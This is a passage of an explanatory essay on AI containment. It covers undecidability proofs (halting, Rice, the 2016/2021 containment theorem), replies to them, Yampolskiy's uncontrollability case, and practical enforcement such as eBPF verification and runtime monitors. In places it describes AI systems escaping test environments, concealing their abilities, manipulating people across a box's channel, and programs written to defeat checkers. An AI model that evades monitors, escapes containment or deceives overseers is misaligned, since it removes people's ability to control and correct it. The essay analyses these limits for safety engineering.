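# AI containment in theory and in practice: impossibility proofs, safety guarantees and who enforces limits on deployed systems

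## What containment means and where proof and practice part

AI containment means keeping the effects of an AI system within a chosen boundary, whatever the system tries to do. The boundary might be one computer, a company's network or a list of permitted actions. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued from the theory of computation that nobody can guarantee the containment of a sufficiently general machine. Other researchers want to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Both positions raise the question of what they mean for deployed systems, the ones that customers, the public or the developer's own staff use today.

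We can conclude little about a running system from a theorem alone, because a theorem describes a mathematical object under certain assumptions. Whether the system stays inside its boundary depends on cables, configuration files and people with the authority to switch things off. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objected that popular summaries treated the containment theorem as a refutation of safe AI design, when it concerns arbitrary programs and engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

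### Stated and enforced constraints

A company that does not want an AI system to use the internet can write "do not use the internet" into the system's instructions, or it can run the system on a machine with no network connection. The instruction is a stated constraint, meaning a limit in a policy, an instruction, a design document or a law. The missing connection is an enforced constraint, because it holds even when the system or its operator does not comply. As long as the system obeys the instruction, neither machine's logs will show any traffic, so an auditor could not use a month of logs to determine which constraint was in place.

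Many arrangements fall somewhere in between. A firewall that blocks forbidden connections enforces the limit against the AI system but not against an administrator who can turn the firewall off, so it always matters whom a constraint is enforced against. Training is harder to classify. A system that has learned to refuse certain requests is limited by more than a written rule, but the refusal depends on the system's own behaviour, and an enforced constraint must not depend on that.

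Cutting the cable also prevents the machine from looking anything up. Designers would much rather have a checker that reads each program before it runs, lets the harmless ones through and stops the rest. Since the 1930s, results in computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do, have offered little hope of building one.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program can confirm that it finishes but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might finish the next day. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to waiting to see whether a kettle will boil.

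Reading the code also can't settle, in general, whether a program halts. If a checker could always correctly answer "halts" or "runs forever", we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Alan Turing proved the essential result in a paper published in 1937.

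Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every possible input. Somebody may still well be able to prove whether a particular program halts.

Safety questions have the same difficulty. Pérez-Acle describes a short, clear program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that since 1742. He ran the program for up to a million steps and it did nothing wrong, but that doesn't show whether it ever will.

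Undecidability is a worst-case result, which means that any method must fail on some input, but it doesn't show how often such inputs turn up. The best evidence that they can be rare among small programs comes from a mathematical game. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) with five internal states halts when started on a blank tape. After removing duplicates and irrelevant variants, they settled all 181,385,789 remaining machines. Because no universal method exists, they used a series of partial ones, moving a machine to the next whenever the result was "unknown". Thirteen machines were still undecided at the end and needed individual proofs, including one that enters its endless loop only after more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps.

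In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues had used this very case to illustrate how hard such questions are, with about 40 machines then unresolved. The difficulty has since moved up by one state. Whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra ever halts depends on an unproved conjecture about a simple sequence of numbers, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that the six-state case will never be finished. (They are knowingly repeating a 1990 prediction about the five-state case, which they had just refuted.)

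Pérez-Acle also ran 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action, and among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, watching the first 128 steps was enough to catch every one that did. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring for ordinary software but less so for containment, where the program may come from a capable system that is searching for a way past the checker, or from a person directing one. Random programs involve no such search, and Pérez-Acle says explicitly that his simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave.

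### What a check can promise

A sound check never approves anything unsafe, though it may reject things that are safe. A complete check approves everything that is safe. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a check that rejects every program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. For a rule like "never perform this action" and programs in general, undecidability rules out a check that is both sound and complete and always reaches a verdict. Containment usually gives up completeness, so any program that can't be verified is rejected, including some harmless ones.

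Software engineers already weigh errors this way. In an annual competition for verification tools, a correct "this program terminates" earns two points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32, so one such mistake cancels sixteen correct "terminates" answers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2025 on the competition's 2,328 termination problems. With ten answers taken per problem and any disagreement counted as "unknown", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind the best specialised tool. Termination is undecidable in general, but the question can usually be answered correctly for these programs.

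The models were much worse at justifying their answers. When GPT-5 correctly reported that a program could run forever, it also had to describe the endless path, and a separate validator accepted the description only 41% of the time. A sceptical engineer might say this is more than a formality, because a gatekeeper who cannot verify an answer has to trust whoever gave it.

It also matters which claim a check is sound for. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on a logic that is sound for the claim "this code can run forever". If the tool reports nothing, the code may still be able to run forever, because the tool can miss cases.

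A mathematical proof gives a stronger guarantee than a check that usually works, but it establishes only its specification, the precise statement of the property being proved. It also depends on a trusted base, which is the hardware, software and people assumed, but not proven, to work correctly. The five-state result illustrates both. A program called Coq verifies the proof's more than 27,000 lines, so a reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only the specification, a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. The trusted base includes Coq, the computer it runs on, and the people who read the 121 lines and agreed that they mean what they should.

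Specifications are harder to write for AI systems because "does no harm" is difficult to state exactly, unlike "never performs operation X". Pérez-Acle concedes that the forbidden operation in his theorems is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

### Three gaps

Things can go wrong in three places between a proof or a promise and a system that stays within its limits. This section names them because every later case involves at least one.

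The **model gap** is the difference between a theorem's model and the real system. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The underlying physics was sound, but the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

The **build gap** lies between a design and how people build and configure it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Verification tools have this gap too. Vanegue and colleagues ran theirs over more than 100 million lines of code and found over 30 new bugs, but also got 203 false alarms. The underlying logic permits no false alarms, so the errors must have come in somewhere between the logic and its use on real code.

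The **enforcement gap** is the difference between having a rule and having someone with the power to enforce it. In 2008, Ord and colleagues argued that the existing safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, should not be treated as final. They added that the collider would very likely start without further analysis, which they could recommend but not require.

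All three gaps can occur with the machine that has no network connection. The model is wrong if the designers assumed that the network was the only way out and somebody carries files off on a memory stick. The build is wrong if a technician removes the cable but leaves the wireless card switched on. Enforcement fails if company policy requires isolation but a manager with a deadline reconnects the machine, and nobody who objects has the authority to stop him. The same questions apply to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it, and to the escapes from AI test environments in July 2026.

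### A bound on failure

Simple arithmetic shows how much a guarantee is worth once its assumptions are in doubt:

P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(failure, given that all assumptions hold)

This follows from assuming the worst case, in which every false assumption leads to a failure. The true probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that a failure occurs while every assumption holds, plus the probability that at least one assumption is false.

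Suppose a system is guaranteed to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaching its boundary if certain assumptions hold, and there is a 1% chance that one of them is false. The overall chance of a breach is then at most 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001, or about 1%. Improving the guarantee a thousandfold, to one in a billion, barely lowers this bound, but halving the chance of a false assumption cuts it almost in half.

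The idea comes from Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that a scientific report on a catastrophic risk gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its argument is right. In their worked example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. That is still far below the worst-case bound of about one in a thousand, because a false assumption often does no damage.

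Each step in a safety argument also adds a chance of error. One safety analysis for an American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would leave a 0.3% chance of a flaw in the argument. A flaw did turn up after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected risk estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis for the CERN machine, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10<sup>-40</sup>, though no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure.

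A figure like 1% would come mostly from judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, observes that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that decision-makers must use them anyway. Ord and colleagues look for firmer evidence in the retraction of scientific papers, and cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the leading ones. This is a lower bound on serious error in published science, and only a rough guide to engineering. A second line of defence that rests on different assumptions reliably helps, because both defences then have to fail.

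Impossibility theorems rest on assumptions too. Those about checking programs typically assume that the programs are written in a language that can express any computation, that time and memory have no fixed limit, and that the checker must give a correct answer for every program. Real computers are finite, which makes the questions decidable in principle but is of almost no help in practice, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

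Designers also have practical ways around the impossibility proofs. They can restrict the programming language or refuse any program that arrives without a proof of safety. A time limit makes the question answerable, though Pérez-Acle shows that in the worst case an always-correct checker needs about as long as running the program to the limit. A runtime monitor doesn't need to predict a program's behavior, because it watches the program run and blocks forbidden actions when the program attempts them. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary programs, although current AI agents often write and run general-purpose code.

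A claim that containment is impossible needs the same scrutiny as a claim that failure is impossible. If a system does not meet a theorem's assumptions, the theorem does not settle whether the system can be contained, and the system may still escape through a badly configured firewall.

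## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues posted their argument as a preprint in 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2021. In the abstract, they changed the claim that "such containment" is impossible to the more careful claim that "total containment" is impossible. The proof, which stayed the same, takes about half a page and needs only the halting problem. Most of the disagreement about it comes from the definitions at the start.

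### The definitions and the proof

The proof defines a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes the state of the outside world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). The machine must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can run any program whose description it receives. Intelligence is not part of this definition. A laptop with a Python interpreter and an internet connection fits it as well as any machine with finite memory can, so if the proof works for a superintelligence, it also works for the laptop.

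Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment in a particular way. A machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, "and allows it otherwise". A machine in a locked room with no cables harms nobody, but by this definition it isn't contained, because the room also blocks every harmless action. The definition therefore requires a check that is both sound and complete. Containment in the ordinary sense, keeping a system's effects inside a boundary, requires only soundness.

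The proof splits containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and permits it if Harm returns "false". Control is trivial to write once Harm exists, so containment depends on whether Harm can be written.

To show that no program can compute Harm for every input, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I:

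```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. T is a pure calculation, cut off from the world, so running it can't hurt anybody. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches its second line, HarmHumans(), which happens exactly when T halts on I. Suppose somebody had written Harm. Given HaltHarm, T and I, it would return "true" if T halts on I and "false" if T runs forever. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so nobody can write Harm.

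Anyone reading the code of the program used in this proof would quickly find the harmful line, but no general procedure can determine whether such a program ever reaches it.

The theorem covers all programs, but a particular superintelligence is one program, and a question that is undecidable over all programs can be easy to answer for one of them. Alfonseca and colleagues address this gap by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can contain any program, and that R's language includes at least one operation like HarmHumans(). Somebody could then give the machine HaltHarm as input, and predicting what the machine does would be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program does.

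This step is weaker than the theorem. An interpreter that runs any program it receives, prints the result and has no other connection to the world can simulate a universal Turing machine, but it can't harm anyone, leaving aside what people do with the printout. Whether a machine will cause harm is undecidable only if an arbitrary calculation can trigger the harmful operation. So the conclusion depends more on how the machine is connected to the world than on how general it is.

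The paper also lists control methods from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including boxing (physical or informational isolation), stunting (inferior hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the machine down when it becomes too dangerous. Boxing a machine doesn't require computing Harm. There are serious objections to boxing, though not mathematical ones. Complete isolation gives up the machine's benefits, and any channel of communication gives it a chance to manipulate the people at the other end.

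Public accounts of the result left out much of this. *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a Max Planck Society press release, described such control as "fundamentally impossible". Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explains in it that a containment algorithm might get stuck, and that nobody could then tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. But if the AI may not act until the algorithm approves, it does not act in either case, so people are safe, though they lose whatever useful work it would have done.

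### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general form of the halting problem result. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever prints the number 7. It is easy to decide whether a program is shorter than a hundred lines, because that depends on how the code is written rather than on what the program does.

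Suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. (If the idle program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if T halts on I and lacks it otherwise, so anyone who could decide the property could also decide halting.

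If HarmHumans() replaces Q, the new program is HaltHarm. The 2021 theorem is therefore a special case of Rice's 1953 theorem, as CSER pointed out in its reply. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice, but only after their proof and to support a further claim, that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Because some programs display superintelligence and others don't, no procedure can determine from arbitrary code whether a program does.

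This result is true but much less alarming than it sounds. Rice's theorem also rules out a procedure that can examine arbitrary code and tell whether it is a working calculator, yet people easily recognise calculators by trying a few sums. Such tests give evidence rather than proof, and a system that concealed its abilities would make that evidence unreliable. That is a good reason to worry about deception, but it does not depend on Rice's theorem.

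### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that T can be any program. If the checker accepts only programs in a language without unlimited loops, every program finishes. HaltHarm then always reaches its second line, so the checker can report that it is harmful without contradiction. The Linux kernel's program checker, covered in a later section, relies on this kind of restriction.

The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory. On a finite computer, the question is decidable in principle, but only for one machine size at a time. Deciding whether HaltHarm is safe on every finite machine would again solve the halting problem, because HaltHarm does harm on some large enough machine if and only if T halts.

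The theorem also requires the checker to be right in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this limitation. Straight after the theorem, the 2021 version mentions approximate methods and concludes that in the best case we must live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which could be as low as one in a trillion. Strictly, the theorem doesn't require any errors, since a checker that may answer "don't know" need never be wrong.

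"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, can't help because it works only for restricted programs. A superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about the language is weak, because most ordinary software is also written in such languages, and engineers have proved some of it correct.

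The point about the world is much better, and it has little to do with computability. A program that sends one email and stops obviously halts, but to decide whether it harms anyone, Harm would have to predict what the recipient does next. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating all harm as a single labelled operation. This simplification is another instance of the model gap, which makes predicting harm in real systems harder than the theorem suggests.

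The paper also does not claim that undecidable means dangerous. We have no proof that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch, but we open apps anyway, with good reason. The researchers think it is not obvious that we could justify the same practical confidence about a superintelligence, and they add that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

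### The Cambridge reply and agents that run code

CSER accepts the theorem but disputes that a result about arbitrary programs applies to AI systems. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers can write much larger programs in a style that makes them easier to verify. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle, because they follow particular procedures for particular purposes.

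AI systems have changed since that reply appeared in February 2021. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model's guarantee of halting is lost when the model is run as an agent. Each step of a language model is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes, and developers cap the length of the output. An agent runs the model in a loop until the model signals that the task is done, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. The most autonomous agents also write and run code. Engineers can still build AI systems that never run arbitrary programs, as CSER suggested, but a coding agent with command-line access can run them.

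Suppose a user pastes the Goldbach program from the previous section into such an agent and asks it to run the code. A gatekeeper that had to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one would first need to settle Goldbach's conjecture. An actual gatekeeper would use a cruder method, such as refusing any program that contains the forbidden operation, running the program on a machine where the operation has no effect, or interrupting the program if it reaches the operation. Each method has a drawback. Interrupting the program, for example, works only for operations that somebody thought to forbid.

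The theorem shows why designers can't avoid some trade-off of this kind. That is awkward for companies whose customers want an agent that can do almost anything, but it does not show that nobody can contain the agent.

CSER also expected a capable system to choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task. It usually would, but agents also take instructions from users and read files and web pages written by strangers, so other people can influence what runs. CSER was also a little too comfortable in suggesting that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra, the six-state machine that nobody can prove halts or runs forever, to be difficult; it was found in a systematic listing of small machines. CSER was more cautious about practical risks, warning that complex AI programs may have unintended consequences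 that could be a great source of risk.

### Systems that always halt

For agents, Melo and colleagues propose in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* to restore the guarantee by building only systems that are certain to stop. They assume a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the system always halts and its input has L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and the judge could in principle check the output for each one. A 50-character question takes up 400 bits, which gives far more possible inputs than anyone could check.

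They therefore suggest a filter. The judge examines the system's output, and if the judge rejects it, the user gets a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The filtered system can never give an output that the judge would reject. Halting matters to them because the judge has nothing to examine if the system never finishes.

A designer can make an agent halt by adding a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues want limits around 2<sup>80</sup> rather than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the number of states of a machine with one megabit of memory. A supercomputer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second could count to 2<sup>80</sup> in two weeks, while 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> has about 300,000 digits. If the agent cannot reach the counter, the limit is enforced. Melo and colleagues also describe a reward that falls the longer the system runs, but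 this guarantees halting only if the system actually maximises the reward and can avoid the penalty by stopping.

The word "resolve" in the paper's title overstates the result. The paper itself states that if a system always halts, whether it is aligned with human values becomes decidable, but the system need not be aligned. It also states that it rephrases established theorems. The result depends almost entirely on the judge, which has to capture what people want and always reach a verdict, and the paper leaves the problem of writing it to others. The judge also examines one output at a time, whereas an agent can do damage through many individually harmless steps, such as taking a small website offline by sending it a million requests.

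### Systems that rewrite themselves

If a system can change its own code, a safety check of the current version may not cover the next one. The HaltHarm argument applies here too. A program could do nothing except store a copy of T and I, then replace itself with HaltHarm(T, I) at its next update. The current version is safe, but the next is safe if and only if T never halts on I. So no procedure can always determine whether an update will preserve safety, even when the current version is known to be safe.

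This assumes that the system may rewrite itself in any way. A developer can allow only certain kinds of change, or pause the system after each update until the new version passes a check that never approves an unsafe version. Updates then take longer, and the check will reject some safe ones. Running a fixed set of tests takes less work but gives no guarantee, because the new version may pass every test and still act unsafely on the next input.

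A second AI system could do the checking, but the theorem implies that no supervisor, however intelligent, can be right about every possible update. It can be sound if it may refuse updates that it can't verify, as can any simpler checker.

### Safe, trusted and general

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under special definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

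The counterexample is a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code to find out whether the program always finishes. If the system answers "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system can't answer "yes" or "no", because either answer would make itself false, so it answers "don't know" and the program stops. A person who trusts the system can follow this reasoning to prove that the program finishes, which the system itself cannot do.

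Retraining the system to handle this program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program around the retrained system. Limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem either. For any limit of T steps, some program provably won't finish within the limit, but a safe system that runs for slightly less than T steps must answer "don't know" about it. This version also applies to finite computers. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities and may be off by as much as 0.25.

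The human has an advantage only because the program is built to consult the AI system and then do the opposite. If it consulted a particular mathematician instead, the AI system could give the correct answer and she could not. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

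This definition of safety also has little to do with containment. An agent that deletes a company's files could still meet it, because deleting files involves no false claim. The theorem matters more for an AI system that checks other programs, because it shows that a checker that never makes a mistake must leave some provable cases undecided.

### From a limit to a case against building

Researchers have responded to the same undecidability with very different proposals. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems out of parts with proven properties. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general systems, and propose letting many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. They tested this in ten ethical debates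 among language models, with 1,029 comments. Contrarian agents changed the opinions of open models much more often than a human provocateur changed those of proprietary ones. Such debates can't show whether a group of misaligned systems would protect anyone.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that such limits count against building superintelligence at all. He begins *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) by arguing that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control highly capable AI.

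He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A solution there would cover the easier cases, and he expects that advancing technology will eventually force people to face it, perhaps with only one attempt. He accepts that simple systems can be fully controlled, and gives a tic-tac-toe program as an example. For the hardest case, he concludes that the best we can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

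The argument about the burden of proof is shakier than it looks. Termination is provably unsolvable in general, and engineers hold an annual competition for tools that solve it anyway, because partial solutions are useful. Yampolskiy would answer that partial control is probably insufficient for a superintelligence. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. To get from undecidability to "do not build it", one needs at least these further premises:

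1. Somebody will otherwise build a system of the worst kind, one that can run arbitrary programs and has the means to do enormous harm.
2. Isolation, restricted designs and blocking actions at run time will fail as well.
3. A system that escapes control is likely to do such harm.
4. The remaining risk is too high for any benefit the system could bring.
5. People can refrain from building it, and can stop others from doing so.

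Current agents make the first premise easier to believe than it was in 2021, at least as far as running arbitrary programs goes.

Most of the disagreement is about the second. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limits on a superintelligence's capabilities are temporary measures at best. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility of the mathematical kind. Undecidability qualifies, but the claim that every box will eventually leak is a judgement about engineering. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his earlier advice that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances", which helps only if the box holds.

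For the third premise, *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a LessWrong discussion of Yampolskiy's work, quotes the claim that without an effective safety programme, misaligned AGI is "the only outcome we will get". That claim would be reason to worry even without a theorem, but undecidability doesn't support it, because it gives no probability that any particular system will do harm. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy expects that even the best case will be an equilibrium in which humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

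The fourth premise can't be that any risk is unacceptable, because that would also rule out the particle collider of the previous section. It has to be that nobody can make the risk small enough, but the theorem sets no lower bound on the risk. Repetition gives Yampolskiy a better argument. If a checker has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly approving each action, and the system takes a billion actions, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The checker for a system that acts constantly therefore needs an extremely low error rate. The rate required depends on how many of the errors would be catastrophic, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet.

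The fifth premise has the same weakness that Yampolskiy finds in research on AI control, because nobody has proved that a worldwide ban on building superintelligence would hold. The ban would itself be only a stated constraint until some authority could find and stop developers who ignored it.

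## The Linux kernel's program checker

Linux engineers use a program checker every day, although a perfect one is impossible. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can access all of a computer's memory, so a faulty program inside it can crash the machine or expose everything on it. eBPF lets people add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what a server is doing. Before such a program runs, the eBPF verifier checks its code and either accepts the program or refuses to load it.

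*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes three requirements that the kernel's verifier checks: a program must use memory safely, have bounded control flow, and finish on every input. The verifier rejects any program it can't verify, including some safe ones. It therefore enforces these limits on the program and its author, but not on an administrator, who can install a different kernel.

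### What the verifier tracks and refuses

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two stages. The first maps the possible jumps between instructions and rejects loops, as well as instructions that the program can never reach. (Current kernels do accept some loops if the verifier can show that they end.)

In the second stage, the verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time along every possible path, without knowing the actual input. For each register (a small storage slot in the processor) and each slot of the program's working memory, it records whether the slot holds nothing yet, an ordinary number or a pointer, which is the address of a piece of memory. It then refuses any program that might do one of the following:

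- read a register or memory slot before writing to it
- read or write memory through anything except a valid pointer, or outside the bounds of the memory it points to
- call a function that is not on the list for that type of program, or call a permitted one with the wrong kind of argument.

For each number, the verifier records the smallest and largest possible values and any individual bits it can determine. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the "yes" branch and the maximum becomes 8 on the "no" branch. Programmers use such tests to get risky instructions accepted. For example, a program that reads the 13th and 14th bytes of a network packet must first check that the packet has at least 14 bytes. The verifier then permits the read on the branch where the packet is long enough.

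The number of paths can grow very quickly, so the verifier skips any path that an earlier check covers. For instance, if it has accepted the rest of a program for every value of a variable from 0 to 100, it doesn't check again for values from 0 to 10.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first is n bytes long, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts directly after it and is at most 800 − n bytes long, so it always fits. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and so loses the fact that the maximum length falls as the start rises. It adds the ranges, finds that the record could end anywhere between 0 and 1,600, and rejects the program.

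Because of this imprecision, small changes that don't affect what a program does, including changes made by the compiler, can turn an accepted program into a rejected one. The error message may not help much, because it marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where the verifier lost the information it needed (*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, 2026).

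The verifier's specification is also narrow. A network filter can be memory-safe and still drop every packet. The verifier guarantees that a program calls kernel functions with valid arguments, but kernel developers must judge whether each function is safe to offer to programs.

### Checks, monitors and rewriting

The verifier decides whether to accept a program before it runs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied runtime monitors, which watch a program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop it at the first attempt to send.

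A monitor can't guarantee that a customer who pays will get the goods. It can block everything except delivery once the seller has taken the money, but the seller may then do nothing. A monitor can't enforce secrecy exactly either. Whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Designers can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages.

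A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a printer is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and can stop the program, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The first assumption can be hard to meet. For example, a rule about sending messages has to cover every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

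*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods. A static check, which must accept or reject a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable rules. One of the paper's examples is a rule against writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, where the startup code is. No static check can decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, for the same reason that nobody can write Harm, but a monitor can wait for the program to attempt such a write.

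The other method is to rewrite the program before running it, for instance by inserting a test before every write to the disk. Hamlen and colleagues treat monitoring as a special case of rewriting. They also found that some rules meet Schneider's conditions even though no monitor can enforce them, so his safety properties are only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce.

In these terms, the eBPF verifier replaces an undecidable rule, "this program is safe", with a stricter decidable one, "this program passes these tests".

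### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Such evidence exists for every violation of a rule like "never perform this action". It is the number of steps the program takes to perform the action, which anyone can confirm by running the program that far. But not every safe program has checkable evidence of compliance, because a program that has followed the rule so far may break it at the next step.

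Other rules are harder to check, because evidence can't always confirm violations either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the program may be leaking its secret, or the other run may just be slower. Or suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. No finite record covers all future customers, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

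Pérez-Acle's general theorem is that evidence can confirm that a program complies with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of its actions is enough to establish compliance, whatever it does later. He therefore advises writing rules that require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. Such rules are easier to check but not necessarily more useful, since a program can sign a statement and then do damage.

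A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, though. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the safe programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a verdict, meet its obligations and admit nothing unsafe exactly when there is a decidable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The set A must contain everything in O and nothing outside P, but it may leave out any other safe program. If O equals P, this becomes Hamlen and colleagues' result about static checks. For eBPF, A is the set of programs the verifier accepts, assuming it is sound. Developers would like O to include every safe program they write, but the 800-byte example shows that it can't.

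If A is very simple, it can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle listed every machine of a certain kind with three, four and five states, and admitted only those that didn't contain the forbidden operation. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. These machines are small enough to classify exactly, so the safe ones were rejected because the rule is crude, not because of undecidability.

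### Time limits and programs written against a checker

If the rule covers only the first T steps, the question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see. Reading the code might seem quicker. To show that it can't always be, Pérez-Acle uses a program that consults the checker about itself:

```
Contrary(T):
    ask the checker whether Contrary(T) is safe for T steps
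    if it answers "safe": perform the forbidden action
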